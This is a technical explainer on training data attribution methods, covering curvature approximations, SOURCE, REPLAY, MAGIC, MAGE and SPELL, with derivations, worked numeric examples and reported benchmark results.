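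The constant $\gamma$ acts much like damping. A large value keeps the samples close to one solution, while a small value may let them move to regions that the training run would never have reached. Either way, the distribution covers parameters near a finished model rather than the results of repeated training, so the warm-start gap remains. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* reports that influence functions computed from Bayesian neural networks were significantly better than the alternatives in almost all of its tests. But those networks learn a distribution over parameters from the start, so the result does not show how well sampling around an ordinary network works.

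### Kronecker factors and better curvature

For anyone who keeps the inverse, the practical problem is the size of $G$. Barez and colleagues describe how K-FAC, a method borrowed from optimisation research, makes it manageable. It ignores curvature that connects different layers, leaving one block per layer. For a fully connected layer with input $h$ and backpropagated gradient $v$, K-FAC approximates the block by

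$$\mathbb{E}\big[(hh^\top)\otimes(vv^\top)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[hh^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[vv^\top\big],$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a block with $10^{12}$ entries. The two factors have two million between them, and one can invert them separately.

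K-FAC computes $v$ with labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the true labels. For cross-entropy, the average outer product of the resulting gradients equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. In the second section's example, the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9. The Hessian was 0.09, but the outer product from the true label was 0.01. Averaging over drawn labels gives $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$.

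Splitting the average into two factors is accurate only if large inputs and large backpropagated gradients occur independently. Suppose a layer has one weight, and $h^2$ and $v^2$ are both 2 on half the data and both 0 on the rest. The true average of $h^2v^2$ is 2, but K-FAC gives $1 \times 1 = 1$. If the large values of $h^2$ and $v^2$ fell on different examples, the true average would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 1. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which gives the correct value in both cases. ASTRA (2025) uses EK-FAC to guide an iterative solver similar to LiSSA. Barez and colleagues report that this gives more accurate solutions with less tuning.

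More accurate curvature estimates reduce solver error, but in most of the networks that Bae and colleagues studied, that error was far smaller than the warm-start gap. A perfect solver would therefore bring influence scores for those networks closer to the PBRF but hardly closer to the results of retraining from scratch. Better curvature estimates might matter more for language models, because solver error was larger in the small transformer and because methods for large models use much cruder approximations than LiSSA.

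The evidence for using better curvature approximations is mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) as finding that K-FAC and EK-FAC have lower approximation error than the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. It also cites fine-tuning experiments in which K-FAC came closer to leave-one-out effects than TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. In other fine-tuning experiments it cites, EK-FAC often did no better than the identity.

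### A controlled test on language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested curvature approximations in language models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical constructions, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), and removed the sentences containing each one from a copy of the training data. They then trained one model on the full data and one on the filtered data. They used as queries only the sentence pairs that the full model judged correctly and the filtered model did not, because the removed sentences had evidently made a difference for these pairs. They did the same for facts, removing sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often those that mentioned only one.

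Each method scored about five million training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on its incorrect partner, such as "the boy hurt herself". For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction being tested, but for reflexives at most 30% did. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten named both entities.

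K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, was consistently the weakest. Correcting for curvature therefore helped, but Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain from using EK-FAC, a more refined correction, instead of K-FAC. All three methods compressed the gradients, which may limit the benefit of a better curvature approximation. BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, returned ten top sentences that all contained reflexives. It matched the best influence method on one other construction but did worse on the remaining two and on facts.

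Finding a sentence with the right property doesn't show that a method can predict the effect of removing it. The filtered models show that a whole group of sentences mattered, but nobody retrained a model without the individual sentences that scored highest. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be real influences. Many of the sentences that lacked the construction but that K-FAC still ranked highly had a related one. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

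Other high scores appear to come from the scoring rule. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their use of cosine similarity, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text, and a more accurate Hessian would not correct this.

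## Can a long training run be summarised in a few segments?

The unrolled formula needs the parameters from every training step, an influence function needs one saved model, and a method called SOURCE typically uses six checkpoints. SOURCE replaces long stretches of training with averages, because the product of the factors $\mathbf{I} - \eta_t H_t$ reduces to a short formula when the curvature stays constant. The same formula connects gradient dot products with influence functions and explains where damping comes from.

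### Constant curvature

Take one direction in parameter space and suppose that the loss has constant curvature $h$ along it. Training lasts $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, and the gradient of example $z$ along this direction stays at $g$. If each batch is a random draw from $n$ examples, $z$ contributes $g/n$ to the average gradient of a step. Removing $z$ therefore displaces the parameter by $\eta g/n$ at every step, and each later step multiplies that displacement by $1-\eta h$. The total is a geometric series:

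$$\frac{g}{n}\,\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta h)^j = \frac{g}{n}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

When $\eta K h$ is close to zero, the last fraction is approximately $\eta K$. Multiplying by the query gradient then gives a gradient dot product, scaled by the total learning rate of the run. When $\eta K h$ is large and $\eta h$ is below 2, so that training is stable, $(1-\eta h)^K$ approaches zero and the fraction approaches $1/h$, the inverse curvature used in influence functions. A theorem extends this second limit to SGD runs that converge.

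Most networks have directions of both kinds at once. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $K = 1000$, the fraction and its possible substitutes are:

| Curvature $h$ | Unrolled sum | Dot product, $\eta K$ | Inverse, $1/h$ | Damped inverse, $1/(h+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 10 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | 10 | −100 | 11.1 |
| −0.2 | 31.9 | 10 | −5 | −10 |

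At $h = 1$, the run is long enough for the parameter to settle, so unrolling and the inverse agree, and the dot product is ten times too large. At $h = 0.01$, the inverse gives the displacement after much longer training, which is about ten times what the parameter reaches in 1,000 steps. At $h = -0.01$, the inverse has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size, because it is valid only near a minimum and the parameter is near a maximum.

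### Why finite training acts like damping

The last column of the table uses a damping constant of $\lambda = 1/(\eta K) = 0.1$. On a flat or upward-curving loss, a constant push of size $g/n$ moves the parameter by at most $\eta K g/n$ in $K$ steps. Damping gives the same limit, since $1/(h+\lambda)$ is at most $1/\lambda = \eta K$ when $h$ is zero or positive. The match is approximate at intermediate values of $h$ and worst near $h = 0.18$, where the damped inverse is 23% too small.

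This gives damping a meaning it lacked in the previous section, where the analyst chose $\lambda$. Koh and Liang's value of 0.01 corresponds to a run in which the learning rates add up to 100. The correspondence fails once the curvature $h$ falls below $-\lambda$, because the damped inverse changes sign while the unrolled sum stays positive and grows.

An iterative solver such as LiSSA adds up the same series, so stopping it early is another form of damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that early stopping mainly shrinks the low-curvature parts of the solution. They separated the solution by curvature and found that accurate influence estimates depend on these parts. A solver that stops too soon therefore misses influence that built up during the real training run.

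### The derivation of SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the constant-curvature formula to neural networks, where the curvature is a matrix that changes during training. The method is called SOURCE, short for "segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation".

Bae et al. (2024) estimate the average effect of removing an example across all the random batches a run could draw, with the starting parameters held fixed. They chose the average because the effect in any one run can be noisy. Their method, SOURCE, therefore does not require a record of the steps at which the run used an example.

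They divide the run into $L$ segments. Segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps with an average learning rate of $\eta_\ell$. Within a segment they make two assumptions. One is stationarity: the batch Hessians all have the same mean $\bar H_\ell$, and the gradients of $z$ all have the same mean $\bar g_\ell$. The other is independence: random deviations from these means at one step are unrelated to those at any other. The average of a product of factors is then the product of their averages, so an earlier displacement passes through the segment as if multiplied by

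$$S_\ell = (\mathbf{I}-\eta_\ell \bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell} \approx \exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell).$$

The matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as $\bar H_\ell$, but each eigenvalue $\sigma$ becomes $e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell\sigma}$. This is the fraction of a displacement in that direction that remains at the end of the segment. If $\eta_\ell K_\ell = 10$, less than 0.01% of the displacement remains in a direction with curvature $\sigma = 1$, and about 90% remains in a direction with $\sigma = 0.01$.

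The steps within the segment also add a displacement of their own, which is the geometric series again:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbf{I}-\exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell)\right)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell.$$

In a flat direction, where the inverse does not exist, the series still has its limit of $\eta_\ell K_\ell$. Carrying each segment's displacement through all the later segments and adding up the results gives the estimate:

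$$I(z,q) \approx \nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L S_{L-1}\cdots S_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell.$$

With a single segment, the estimate is approximately a damped influence function that uses the average gradient and Hessian over the run instead of their values at the final model.

Independence is the less obvious assumption, because each step starts where the last one ended, so a run that enters a flat region tends to stay there for a while. Suppose $\eta K = 10$ and the curvature is 0 throughout half of all possible runs and 0.2 throughout the rest. On average, 57% of a displacement survives, but SOURCE would use the mean curvature of 0.1 and predict 37%.

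### A small test of stationarity

The data 1, 2 and 3 show why it helps to divide a run into segments. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes 15 gradient steps on the average loss of all three examples, with a learning rate of 0.1, which brings the parameter to 1.59. The curvature is 1 throughout, but the gradient of example 1 is $\theta - 1$, which starts at $-1$ and becomes positive once the parameter passes 1. Example 1 therefore pushes the parameter up in the early steps and down in the later ones.

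Exact unrolling gives a first-order displacement of $+0.036$ for removing the 1. SOURCE with one segment gives $-0.015$, because the average gradient over the run is slightly negative and the formula doesn't account for later training having mostly erased the effect of the early steps. With three segments of five steps each, SOURCE gives $+0.028$. Dividing the run restores the correct sign and most of the size, even though the true gradient still changes within each segment.

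### Checkpoints, curvature and cost

In practice, Bae and colleagues save a few checkpoints, assign them to segments, and average the gradients and curvature over the checkpoints in each segment. Most of their experiments use six checkpoints and three equal segments, for early, middle and late training. Exact unrolling would have to store all of the roughly 1,900 steps in their Fashion-MNIST run.

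SOURCE estimates the curvature with EK-FAC, which gives eigenvectors and eigenvalues directly, so applying the exponential only requires changing the eigenvalues. None of these eigenvalues is negative. This keeps the exponential from growing out of control, but it loses one advantage of unrolling, which can capture growth along directions of negative curvature. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the unrolled sum for a direction with curvature $-1$ is about 21,000, whereas SOURCE with a Gauss–Newton matrix can never give more than 10.

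Using $C$ checkpoints takes about $C$ times as much computation as an influence function with the same curvature approximation, since each checkpoint needs its own training gradients and EK-FAC statistics. A faster version averages the parameters in each segment and computes the gradients and statistics once at that average, which reduces the factor to $L$, the number of segments. Both versions need the learning rates and step counts of the original run. For momentum of 0.9, Bae and colleagues multiply the learning rate by ten to account for the updates that carry over. For AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's update, they also need the scaling factors, and they use a cruder, diagonal curvature estimate inside the exponential.

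### How well SOURCE predicted retraining

To measure the LDS on Fashion-MNIST, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained ten networks on each. Averaging over the ten reduces the noise from random seeds, so the test measures the average effect over runs. They computed each method's scores from one trained model and then from ten, combining the results:

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
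|---|---|---|
| Similarity of last hidden layer | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HyDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one model did about as well as influence functions with ten. Estimating influence by training 512 models on random halves of the data and comparing those trained with and without each example scored only 0.11. This retraining estimate is unbiased, but 512 models are far too few to average out the noise.

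HyDRA scored low in Bae and colleagues' test, but it closely matched exact unrolling in its own Fashion-MNIST test, where the learning rate fell during training. Bae and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so the Hessian factors that HyDRA omits had more effect.

Some of SOURCE's lead over influence functions may come from damping. Bae and colleagues set the damping of their influence functions to $10^{-8}$, which allows a nearly flat direction to dominate the score. With their Fashion-MNIST settings, each SOURCE segment has an implicit damping of about 0.005. SOURCE was already effective with a single segment, though more segments usually improved it. Influence functions also improve with a more accurate inverse. With the solver of Wang and colleagues (2025), they reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and for a convolutional network the LDS of an average over several models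 rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. Better use of the final model can therefore achieve some of what SOURCE gains from the trajectory, at least for networks trained close to convergence.

SOURCE had the highest LDS of the methods compared when each used one model, on tasks ranging from regression to fine-tuning GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. With ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. But all the methods scored much lower when the retrained networks were missing only one example. Bae and colleagues attribute this to noise from the random seed, which hides such small effects. Their results with linear models support that explanation. Solving for the exact optimum removed the noise, and influence functions then predicted the effects of single removals very well. SOURCE's good results in networks are for large groups of examples, so they don't establish that its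 score for any one example is accurate.

The subset-removal test is closer to how people use these scores. Bae and colleagues chose 100 test examples that five trained models all classified correctly. For each test example, they removed the training examples with the highest scores, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the retrained models misclassified the test example on average. Testing one method this way can take 1,800 training runs. Removing the examples SOURCE selected caused more misclassifications than removing those the other methods selected, including on CIFAR-10.

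### Unfinished training and training in stages

SOURCE should have its clearest advantage when training stops early, because influence functions assume that training has converged in every direction. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on Fashion-MNIST and on the concrete-strength data, after corrupting 30% of the labels or target values. SOURCE did best, followed by TracIn and then influence functions, which had ranked above TracIn in the table. The constant-curvature formula predicts this result, because after a short run most directions are still in the regime where a dot product is nearly right and an inverse is far too large.

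Linear models have convex losses, so a test on them isolates the effect of stopping early. After three epochs of linear or logistic regression, SOURCE with one segment had a higher LDS than influence functions at every removal fraction tested. The gap shrank as training continued.

Training in stages raises a different problem. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, its final parameters need not be a minimum for the first. An influence function has no way to represent the order, so Bae and colleagues had to pool the two datasets to compute it. SOURCE gives each stage its own segment. The influence of an example from the first stage is then

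$$I(z,q) \approx \nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top S_2\, r_1,$$

with the size of the first dataset in place of $n$. The factor $S_2$ estimates how much of the example's effect survives the second stage.

The first test used handwritten digits, with training first on images rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then on images rotated by 30. In the second, a network trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. In both tests, the queries came from the second stage and the scores ranked examples from the first. SOURCE again predicted the results of retraining well compared with the other methods. In both the short runs and the staged ones, SOURCE with a single model usually did better than its competitors with ten.

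### Influence that changes between phases of learning

All these tests used small networks or fine-tuning, where curvature and gradients may change fairly smoothly. The stationarity assumption is harder to defend if a network learns in distinct phases. Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect abrupt changes. They use the previous section's Bayesian influence function, which measures influence as the covariance between two losses over many parameter settings.

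Suppose that during a transition a share $\pi$ of the probability lies on settings typical of the old phase and the rest on settings typical of the new one. The covariance is then the average covariance within the two phases plus

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_z\,\Delta_q,$$

where $\Delta_z$ and $\Delta_q$ are the differences in average loss between the phases for the training example and the query. If both losses fall by 1, this term is 0.25 when the probability is evenly split and only 0.01 when 99% of it lies on one side. Influence can therefore peak briefly during the transition. If one loss falls while the other rises, the term is negative, and it can reverse the sign of the total.

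Lee and colleagues checked the prediction in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of various plants and animals. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. "Dog" helps with "sparrow" while the network is learning to separate animals from plants, but hurts once it starts to separate mammals from birds. When they retrained the network without "dog" and compared the losses throughout training, they found a similar pattern. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the estimated peak in influence.

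For the Pythia language models, they estimated influence between types of token. Influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Other researchers had found that the circuit for copying such patterns develops over the same period. Opening and closing brackets and similar delimiters helped one another very early in training but soon began to hurt one another. They did not retrain the Pythia models to obtain these estimates. In a separate small language model, however, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

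Lee and colleagues warn that opposite effects from different phases could cancel in a cumulative score such as SOURCE's. This is correct if the question is how the final model would differ without the example, because the real effects cancel too, but it hides what the example did in each phase. The greater risk to accuracy is averaging gradients from two phases before accounting for how much later training erases. This is why using one segment gave the wrong sign for the data 1, 2 and 3. A segment covering the first 30,000 steps of a Pythia run would average over the whole rise in influence between repeated patterns.

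Bae and colleagues acknowledge that gradients and curvature may change drastically when a large transformer is trained from scratch. They suggest using more segments, which takes more compute, and choosing the boundaries automatically from changes in the gradients or the Hessian. Their experiments used fixed boundaries, and their language-model test started from a pre-trained GPT-2.

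## Can the exact derivative of a whole training run be computed?

SOURCE averages gradients and curvature over long stretches of training, partly because exact unrolling needs the model's state at every step. REPLAY, an algorithm from 2025, avoids storing all these states by recomputing each one shortly before using it. This made the exact metagradient practical to compute for much larger models than those of Hara and colleagues. The MAGIC method uses REPLAY to predict the effect of removing training examples.

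### Why the backward pass runs out of memory

The software that trains neural networks computes gradients by reverse-mode differentiation. It runs a calculation forwards, stores the intermediate results, and applies the chain rule from end to beginning. This takes only a few times as long as the original calculation, however many inputs there are, but the storage grows with the number of operations. A training run is a calculation, so in principle the same method could differentiate all of it. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that this would require terabytes of storage even for a toy network trained on MNIST.

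Differentiating one training step at a time takes less storage. One saves only the state after each step, which consists of the parameters and whatever the optimiser carries forward, and recomputes the operations inside a step when the backward pass reaches it. Hara and colleagues did this. The storage still grows with the length of the run. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a one-gigabyte parameter vector that changes tens of thousands of times, which would take tens of terabytes to store. The Adam optimiser triples this, because it also keeps two running averages for every parameter.

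In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) studied forward and backward accumulation for tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Forward accumulation let them adjust these settings during training, but it is too slow when every training example has its own weight.

### Running training in reverse

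Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the trajectory by working out each state from the one after it. This is impractical for plain SGD, because undoing a step requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are what one is trying to find. Momentum solves the problem by adding a velocity $v$ to the state. With momentum $\mu$ and batch loss $L_t$, a training step is

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - (1-\mu)\nabla L_t(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t v_{t+1}.$$

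To reverse it, one first subtracts the velocity to recover the parameters, then computes the gradient there and recovers the velocity:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \eta_t v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\mu)\nabla L_t(\theta_t)}{\mu}.$$

In exact arithmetic this retraces the run, but on a computer it fails. Each multiplication by $\mu = 0.9$ rounds away a little of the velocity, and each division by 0.9 on the way back magnifies the error. Over 100 steps, the divisions alone magnify an early rounding error about 38,000 times.

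Maclaurin and colleagues therefore saved the digits that rounding would destroy. At $\mu = 0.9$, this takes 0.15 bits per number per step on average, about 200 times less than storing a new 32-bit number. They argue that some storage is unavoidable because training ideally brings many different starting points to the same optimum, so the starting point cannot be recovered from the optimum alone.

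They used the method to tune small networks, in one case setting a separate learning rate for each layer at each of 100 steps. Engstrom and colleagues did not build on it because it does not work with plain SGD and requires a fixed-precision number format that large-scale training does not support.

### REPLAY

REPLAY recomputes the trajectory forwards instead. Training must be deterministic, with the starting parameters, batch order and other random choices fixed, so that rerunning it from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. Saving every second state, for example, halves the storage and adds the computation of half a training run. Maclaurin and colleagues had considered this approach but judged that it would still take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps.

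Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, reduces the memory much further by applying the idea recursively. It divides the run into $k$ segments and trains through it once, saving only the state at the start of each segment. It then repeats this process on the last segment until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It differentiates backwards through these, deletes them, and moves to the states before them. The saved states form a tree with $k$ branches at every node.

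For example, in a run with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, and $k = 2$, REPLAY trains from state 0 to state 7, saving states 4 and 6 on the way. Once the backward pass has used states 7 and 6, REPLAY deletes them and takes one step from state 4 to recover state 5. After using states 5 and 4, it goes back to state 0 and retrains to state 3, saving state 2 on the way. After using states 3 and 2, it takes one step from state 0 to recover state 1. This takes 12 training steps instead of 7, but REPLAY keeps at most four states in memory at once.

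For a run of $T$ steps, the tree has about $\log_k T$ levels. REPLAY stores up to $k$ states per level and recomputes at most about one run's worth of steps per level, so its storage is on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and its computation is on the order of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. The table applies these formulas to a run of about 4,096 steps, assuming a billion-parameter model trained with Adam, whose state takes up 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

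| Branches, $k$ | States stored | Storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.3 TB | 13 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.6 TB | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 1.5 TB | 3 |
| No tree, every state saved | 4,096 | 49 TB | 1 |

The backward pass adds to the compute required because it differentiates through gradients, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. It also lacks the specialised software that makes normal training fast. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute for one metagradient at three to five times that of training the model.

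Engstrom and colleagues designed REPLAY to improve training rather than explain it. It can compute the metagradient with respect to almost any continuous setting, including the learning rate, which an influence function cannot handle because the learning rate does not appear in the loss. In one experiment, they altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images by repeatedly following the metagradient of the validation loss. Models trained on the altered data reached 78% test accuracy instead of 92%, while the best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

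### MAGIC

MAGIC applies REPLAY to example weights. It fixes all the randomness in a training run and computes the metagradient of the query loss $f$ at $w = \mathbf{1}$. Write each update as $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The backward pass starts with the gradient $u$ of the query loss with respect to the final state. At each step, it adds

$$\nabla_w\big(h_t(s_t,w)^\top u\big)$$

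to the metagradient and then replaces $u$ with $\nabla_{s_t}\big(h_t(s_t,w)^\top u\big)$.

For plain SGD, the derivative is the backward accumulation from the second section with the opposite sign, summed over every use of an example. Writing the update in terms of the whole state, including the optimiser's running averages, extends this to momentum and Adam. Leaving out an example also changes those averages, which alter later updates.

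To predict the effect of removing a set $S$ of examples, MAGIC adds up their entries in the metagradient and changes the sign:

$$f(\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1}_S) - f(\mathbf{1}) \approx -\sum_{i\in S}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_S$ has a 1 for each removed example and zeros elsewhere. A single metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible removal.

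MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, apart from rounding. It does not simplify the Hessian, assume convergence or average over segments. The prediction is still approximate, because removing an example is not a small change in its weight. In the three-step run on the data 1, 2 and 3, the estimate for removing the 3 was 5% too small. For removing both the 2 and the 3, the same derivatives give a predicted increase in query loss of 1.078, which is 12% smaller than the true increase of 1.231.

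### How well MAGIC predicted retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 12 epochs and predicted its loss on 50 test images. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 125 million parameters on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia and predicted its loss on 50 others. Finally, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, on about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, and predicted its loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For Gemma they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

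MAGIC was tested on each model by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same randomness, and comparing the results with its predictions. The baselines were TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC, and their LDS stayed below 0.4 in most settings. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9, against about 0.25 for the best baselines. For Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while the baselines did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in magnitude to the true losses.

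These scores are much better than the rank correlations Hara and colleagues found for neural networks, even though both methods compute the same derivative for plain SGD. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the test conditions. Ilyas and Engstrom measured the effect of removing hundreds or thousands of examples at once from a large dataset, and they trained their models in ways that make the final loss change smoothly with the weights. The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC also favours MAGIC, because every retrained model shared the random choices of the one run that MAGIC differentiates. Two of the three models started from pre-trained parameters, so their scores cover only the fine-tuning data.

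MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen and colleagues measured this decline in a ResNet-9 trained for 20 epochs. Averaged over ten random seeds, the LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the images removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. They saw no decline in a language model with 92 million parameters, where the LDS was 0.995 with 1% removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. They had fine-tuned this model for only 256 steps at a low learning rate, so removing 5% of the data probably changed it too little for curvature to matter.

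Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors, since it is nearly perfect when little data is removed. This doesn't extend to large removals. When 20% of the data is removed, a linear regression fitted to many models retrained with that much missing could predict better than MAGIC, which uses the tangent at the full dataset, though the regression would take far more computation.

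### The cost of one replay per query

MAGIC still needs a separate backward pass for each query, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of queries. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC for one CIFAR-10 test image. But the computation those methods need barely changes with more queries, so MAGIC loses its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Explaining 500 queries would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

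Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by treating the queries together. They arrange the metagradients in an influence matrix $Y$, with a row for each of $m$ queries and a column for each of $n$ training examples. The entry $Y_{qi}$ is the derivative of query $q$'s loss with respect to the weight of example $i$, or minus the estimated influence. By the chain rule,

$$Y = V^\top J,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the query gradients at the end of training and $J$ holds the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the example weights.

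A replay normally starts from one query gradient and returns one row of $Y$. Because differentiation is linear, it can also start from a weighted sum of query gradients, $Vz$, and return the same weighted sum of rows, $z^\top Y$. With equal weights, for instance, one replay gives the influence of every training example on the average query loss, but not on each query's loss separately.

### The projection

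Suppose there is only enough computation for $B$ replays, where $B < m$. Each replay returns a vector of length $n$, which Chen and colleagues call a measurement. They estimate each row of $Y$ by its projection onto the span of the measurements, which is the closest vector to that row that can be made by adding multiples of the measurements.

Projecting an unknown row $Y_q$ onto a measurement $u$ requires their dot product. This looks circular, but it can be rewritten as

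$$Y_q u^\top = v_q^\top (J u^\top),$$

where $v_q$ is the gradient of query $q$. The vector $Ju^\top$ describes how the final parameters would move if the example weights changed in proportion to $u$. One forward pass of differentiation through training computes it, and it serves all the queries. Each replay therefore needs an additional forward pass, but no replay for any individual query.

Chen and colleagues credit the forward pass to Sam Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). Gunn's method stores random projections of a training run's Taylor coefficients, including terms beyond the first order, and uses them to predict the result of deleting a small set of examples. It assumes that the model's output is stable when the data changes.

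### MAGE and SPELL

The best combinations to measure depend on what the estimate is for. One objective is reconstruction, which makes the estimated matrix $\hat{Y}$ as close as possible to $Y$ overall. For a projection, the squared error is

$$\|Y - \hat{Y}\|^2 = \|Y\|^2 - \|\hat{Y}\|^2,$$

so long rows matter most. The other objective, attribution, is a high average LDS, which counts every query equally. Provided that the full metagradient predicts retraining well, the LDS for query $q$ is approximately $\|\hat{Y}_q\|/\|Y_q\|$, the length of the projected row as a share of the true row's length.

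These objectives can favour different measurements. Suppose one query has the row $(10, 0)$, two others each have $(0, 1)$, and there is time for one replay. Replaying the first query recovers its row and leaves an error of 14% of the matrix's total size, but the other two rows are estimated as zero, so the average share of row length recovered is one third. Replaying the sum of the other two queries recovers both rows and raises the average to two thirds, but the error in the matrix rises to 99%.

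MAGE (metagradient approximation by Gram eigendirections) is designed for reconstruction. The ideal combinations come from the singular value decomposition of $Y$, but computing that requires the whole matrix. MAGE instead forms the matrix of dot products between query gradients, $V^\top V$, and measures the combinations given by its leading eigenvectors. This works well if queries with similar gradients also have similar rows in $Y$.

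SPELL (spherical estimation for the linear datamodeling score at low budgets) is designed for attribution. It starts with the same combinations as MAGE, which give a rough estimate of each row's length. It then divides by these lengths before choosing each new combination, so that queries with short rows also count. A lower limit on the estimated lengths keeps a query whose row length is badly underestimated from dominating the next measurement.

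### What fewer replays can recover

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on the ResNet-9 and the 92-million-parameter language model. They had fine-tuned the language model on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple stories. Each query was the model's loss on the word or word fragment following a new passage. They computed the full influence matrix for comparison and retrained 300 models at each removal fraction to measure the LDS. The table shows the results for 500 queries and 100 replays, with 1% of the data removed. The error is the size of $Y - \hat{Y}$ relative to the size of $Y$.

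| Method | ResNet-9, error | ResNet-9, LDS | Language model, error | Language model, LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 100 of the queries | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| MAGIC, 500 replays | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each method did best on the objective it was designed for. However, MAGE's reconstruction error was only slightly smaller than that of the principal-components method, which measures the same combinations but skips the projection. For attribution, random combinations did slightly better than MAGE.

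SPELL kept about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the replays. With 50 replays, its LDS fell to 0.34 for ResNet-9 and 0.39 for the language model. This is a substantial loss of accuracy, so someone who cares about 100 particular queries would do better to replay those individually. Chen and colleagues compared SPELL only with other ways of using replays. They did not test whether it predicts retraining better than TRAK or EK-FAC, which take about as much compute as SPELL does with 50 or 100 replays.

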